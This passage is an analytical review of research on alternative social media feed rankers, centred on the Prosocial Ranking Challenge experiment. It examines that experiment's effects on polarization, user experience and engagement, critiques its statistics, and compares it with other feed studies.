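Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 lower. So the algorithm was not simply giving people the politics they wanted, although the gap is modest.

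*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests one way such a gap could grow. Democrats on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm may treat those replies as a reason to show them more such posts. The study's data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Milli's team then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

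Most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before, and how people felt about either side did not differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's. Asking people what they want is therefore not enough to reduce hostility between groups, because many people are content to see their opponents insulted.

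The method worked better when the researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. The resulting feed had far less hostility toward opponents and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. This supports the idea behind the synthesis that a ranking formula needs measures of several values, not just a better measure of what each user wants.

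The test was small. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, whereas a platform could search for civil posts from the other side. They recorded reactions to single tweets, not lasting attitudes. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers name Stray's center, CHAI, as the study's funder and thank Stray for feedback.

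### What Stray says about legal duties

Stray's writing on regulation is mostly about getting better evidence from companies. In *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, Stray (2022) said that lawmakers could not rely on a neutral feed. A proposed American law would have protected platforms that sorted posts by date, by popularity or at random, but sorting by date rewards people who post constantly. He also doubted that publishing source code would help much, because there is so much of it and it may reveal nothing about what happens to users. He preferred to give researchers protected access to data on what people saw and did.

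Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, sketched a law that would let outside researchers run experiments on platforms. A scientific body could approve the proposals, and platform employees would help carry them out. Companies already run hundreds of experiments a week, but they might stop testing for harm if the law only made them publish the results, so the authors want outsiders to be able to start experiments too. They concede that forcing a platform to reorder posts might violate the First Amendment in the United States.

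Stray is more tentative about regulating outcomes. The 2024 article says it "might be better to regulate outcomes" than to dictate designs, because rules about designs can ban harmless uses of a technology and soon go out of date. In his 2022 talk, he said regulators would have to agree on what to measure, how to separate the algorithm's effects from people's own behavior, and how bad a result must be to break the law. They would have to do this separately for social media, news, music and shopping. The 2024 synthesis makes no specific policy recommendations.

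In these texts, Stray supports legally backed research access and is open to rules about outcomes, but takes no position on whether the law should require platforms to optimize for well-being.

*Better Feeds*, an expert group's report summarized in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), proposes something close to such a duty. Platforms would have to design every user's default feed for "long-term user value", meaning what people want when they think about it. The group proposes this mainly for countries outside the United States. Within the United States, its proposed default would cover only minors. Platforms would also have to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish how they compare with other users, which could reveal slow effects like those Facebook saw after two years. But long-term user value is still about individual users, so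 a platform might meet that standard by showing people fewer posts from the other side, as the Twitter audit suggests.

Researchers who lack a platform's cooperation can pay people to install a browser extension that changes their feed. This does not work for phone apps, which by some estimates account for more than 80% of social media browsing.

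## 2024 to 2026: The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tests five alternative feeds

Stray and his colleagues used such an extension to test whether different ranking could make Americans less hostile toward their political opponents. CHAI launched the project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in January 2024 as a competition with $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms, or rankers. It received 21 entries, and a panel of academic judges chose eight finalists. The number of finalists the team could test depended on how many participants it could recruit, and the team settled on three. It added two rankers of its own choice, built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped pay for testing them.

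The extension ran in the Chrome browser on desktop computers. When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension took the first posts the platform had selected, typically about 50, and sent their text to the team's server. A ranker there could reorder, remove or add posts before anything appeared on screen. To give everyone a similar delay, the extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged.

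Finding participants was difficult. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension. The final sample is the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week. The project cost almost a million dollars, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

The team surveyed participants when they signed up, in the week before the November 2024 election (5,700 responses), and before the January 2025 inauguration (3,739 responses). *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), an entry in a public trial registry, listed ten primary outcomes before the experiment began. The main test, also planned in advance, pools the five rankers and compares how answers changed among everyone who had a ranker with how they changed in the control group.

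### What the rankers changed

The two Jigsaw rankers only reorder posts and comments. Uprank Bridging sorts them by a "bridging" score, the average of six classifier scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and us-versus-them language. "Toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. In an invented example, post A politely explains a local tax, and post B tells a moving personal story that ends by blaming the other party.

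| | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Uprank Bridging puts post B first. The penalties take 0.30 off its score, which puts post A first.

The team dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive comments.

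The three competition winners bring in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about Democrats and Republicans, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It can also pick a post the user probably disagrees with from a source they usually agree with.

Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that both the average Republican and the average Democrat should find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A language model predicts how each would rate a post, but the team did not systematically check these predictions against real people's ratings.

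Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics. The posts match topics already in the user's feed and make up at most 15% of what the user sees.

### A small fall in polarization

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.012, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 0.05. The thermometer gap on its own narrowed by 1.48 points from an average of about 40, but this change is statistically significant only at the 10% level, while the fall in the full index meets the usual, stricter 5% level. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the team equates the narrower gap with reversing two and a half years of that increase.

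About half of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Warmth toward opponents rose by 0.025 standard deviations and warmth toward their own party fell by 0.028, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. Much of the narrower gap may therefore not reflect less hostility toward opponents.

The results for each ranker are below. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

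| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time | Combined time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† |
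| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it can't tell the rankers apart by their effects on polarization. Add News is at the top of the polarization column and Diverse Approval is at the bottom, but each estimate has a standard error of almost 0.02. For the same reason, the data are only weak evidence that penalizing outrage works better than promoting constructive posts alone.

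On average, the rankers had no detectable effect on empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Add News was originally meant to increase news knowledge, but it did not. Among participants who did not lean Democratic, however, knowledge scores fell by 0.147 standard deviations across the five rankers.

Well-being did not change either. The estimate is −0.003 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.019, so an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. Four of the rankers aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to inform people, so the experiment did not test Stray's 2020 idea of optimizing for well-being. But the result suggests that a company can't assume a less divisive feed will also make people feel better.

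The researchers report that social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But in the questionnaire as printed, 0 means that most people can be trusted and 100 means that "you can't be too careful". The researchers don't mention reversing the scale, and if they didn't, the 1.7-point change was a fall in trust.

Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The survey asked whether in the past two weeks they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something "bad for the world". Their combined answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The team suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and that these rankers may have replaced posts people valued. The second explanation doesn't fit Add News well, because that ranker removed no posts.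 The team admits it never really tested the rankers on users or refined them, as a company would before a launch.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". That is true of X, where active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford noted that engagement dropped on two of the three platforms, despite the headline.

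These changes are small in minutes but larger as a share of the little time participants spent on these sites in their desktop browsers: about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Time fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Facebook's loss is proportionally larger than the 5% that Mark Zuckerberg attributed to the changes of late 2017. Time on all three platforms together fell by 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, which is significant only at the 10% level. That small total decline is reassuring for society as a whole, but Facebook earns nothing from the extra time its users spend on X.

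Another problem is that the pooled time figures match the results for the two Jigsaw rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, which the researchers don't explain. The regression formula may explain the match. It compares people who enrolled on the same day and are equally far into the experiment on the same date, and it counts the control group's time in the experiment from the start of the earliest rankers, which were Jigsaw's. Most people with the three later rankers would then have no control participants to be compared with, so they would barely affect the estimate.

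If so, the published gain on X describes only two of the five rankers. A simple average of the five separate results would be a gain of about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day and on all three platforms by 0.30 minutes, so at least one of these feeds did reduce engagement. The survey results use a different formula and don't have this problem.

The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker best supports the subtitle. It significantly reduced polarization, with no detectable change in reported experience or combined time. However, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 4% of combined time, and the ranker reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day.

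The researchers' more modest conclusion, that a platform's existing algorithm isn't always the best available compromise between business and social goals, is better supported. Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had pushed its algorithm so far toward infuriating content that participants found the alternatives a relief.

### How solid is the polarization result?

The team hoped to recruit about 15,000 people and keep up to 12,000 of them until the last survey. Only 53% of the final sample answered either follow-up survey, so the findings about attitudes depend on roughly 5,000 people. Completion rates were almost the same with and without a ranker, which makes it less likely that dropouts created the effect. But people who keep a research extension on their computer may respond differently to a new feed than others would.

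The effect is also smaller than the experiment was designed to detect. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about 1,500 people per ranker would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Pooling the rankers made smaller effects detectable, but the main result now applies to a mixture of feeds that no platform would adopt.

With ten primary outcomes, one may well cross the 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers describe no correction for this. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization, at about 0.02, would not meet that standard, but the worsening of users' experience would. The standard is arguably too strict for polarization, since most of the rankers were designed to change it. All five estimates also point in the same direction, although they are not independent because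 they share a control group.

Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the rankers had no significant effect on polarization (estimate −0.015, standard error 0.016). Most of the benefit may have come through X, or half the sample may have been too small to show it. When the team excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate returned to −0.027. The experiment therefore can't establish that the rankers would reduce polarization on Facebook or Reddit alone.

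People had also used their new feeds for less than six months when they gave their opinions. The Jigsaw rankers started on September 6, but the other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. When the pre-election survey opened on October 29, people with those three rankers had seen an altered Facebook feed for eight days. By the last survey, they had seen it for about three months. The published estimate combines both surveys, and the earlier one had more responses. The team argues that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months, so the final answers should reflect a lasting effect. That is plausible, but nobody measured attitudes after January.

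### What other experiments found

The result may seem to conflict with studies that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 election. In one, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. They found no measurable effect on polarization or seven other attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

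Stray's team thinks the algorithms explain the difference in results. The Meta study changed whose posts people saw, not how constructive the posts were, and much of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources. But the two results may not differ, because Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the size of the Challenge's effect. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found no change in affective polarization when they switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds.

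In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to change how much hostile political content 1,256 people saw on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Pushing flagged posts far down the feed for a week made people 2.11 points warmer toward the other party. Another group saw more flagged posts and became 2.48 points colder. Neither change to the feed significantly affected engagement.

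The effect reversed when the researchers reversed the treatment, which is good evidence that a feed's content can affect hostility. The Challenge team compares the 2.11 points with its own 1.5 and sees the beginnings of a replicable finding. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward opponents, whereas the Challenge's figure also includes people cooling toward their own party. Piccardi's participants also had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, against about three minutes in the Challenge, where many participants didn't use X. The larger effect is therefore not surprising, and it lends some support to the idea that more exposure would bring bigger changes.

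William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply algorithms. They assigned each of 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed maximized predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extremely active accounts and toxic posts. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People using the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

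After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This suggests that a calmer feed doesn't have to worsen people's experience, as it did in the Challenge. But the comparison is limited because Brady's team designed the engagement feed itself, while the Challenge competed with algorithms that companies had spent years refining. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the university's account reports how hostile people thought others were, which isn't the same as how hostile they felt themselves.

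### Would the effect be larger on a real platform?

Stray and his colleagues expect that a platform adopting these rankers would see a bigger fall in polarization than the experiment did, for three reasons. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, but a platform could. People who become less polarized tend to share less divisive material, which would affect their friends' feeds. And if constructive posts reached more people, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write them.

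The argument about phones is the strongest, since participants still saw the ordinary feed for much of the day. But more exposure could also further reduce the time users spend on Facebook and further worsen their experience. Creators' incentives are harder to predict, as Facebook found with "meaningful social interactions". Creators could learn to write posts that a classifier scores as compassionate but are just as partisan. An experiment on scattered individuals can't show which response would dominate.

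When the team announced its results in March 2026, several members were already working on GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and other apps built on the same protocol. They want it to let people use "prosocial" feeds and create their own. It would work without an extension, so it could allow the repeated user testing that the Challenge lacked. But people would have to choose these feeds, and most keep the default.
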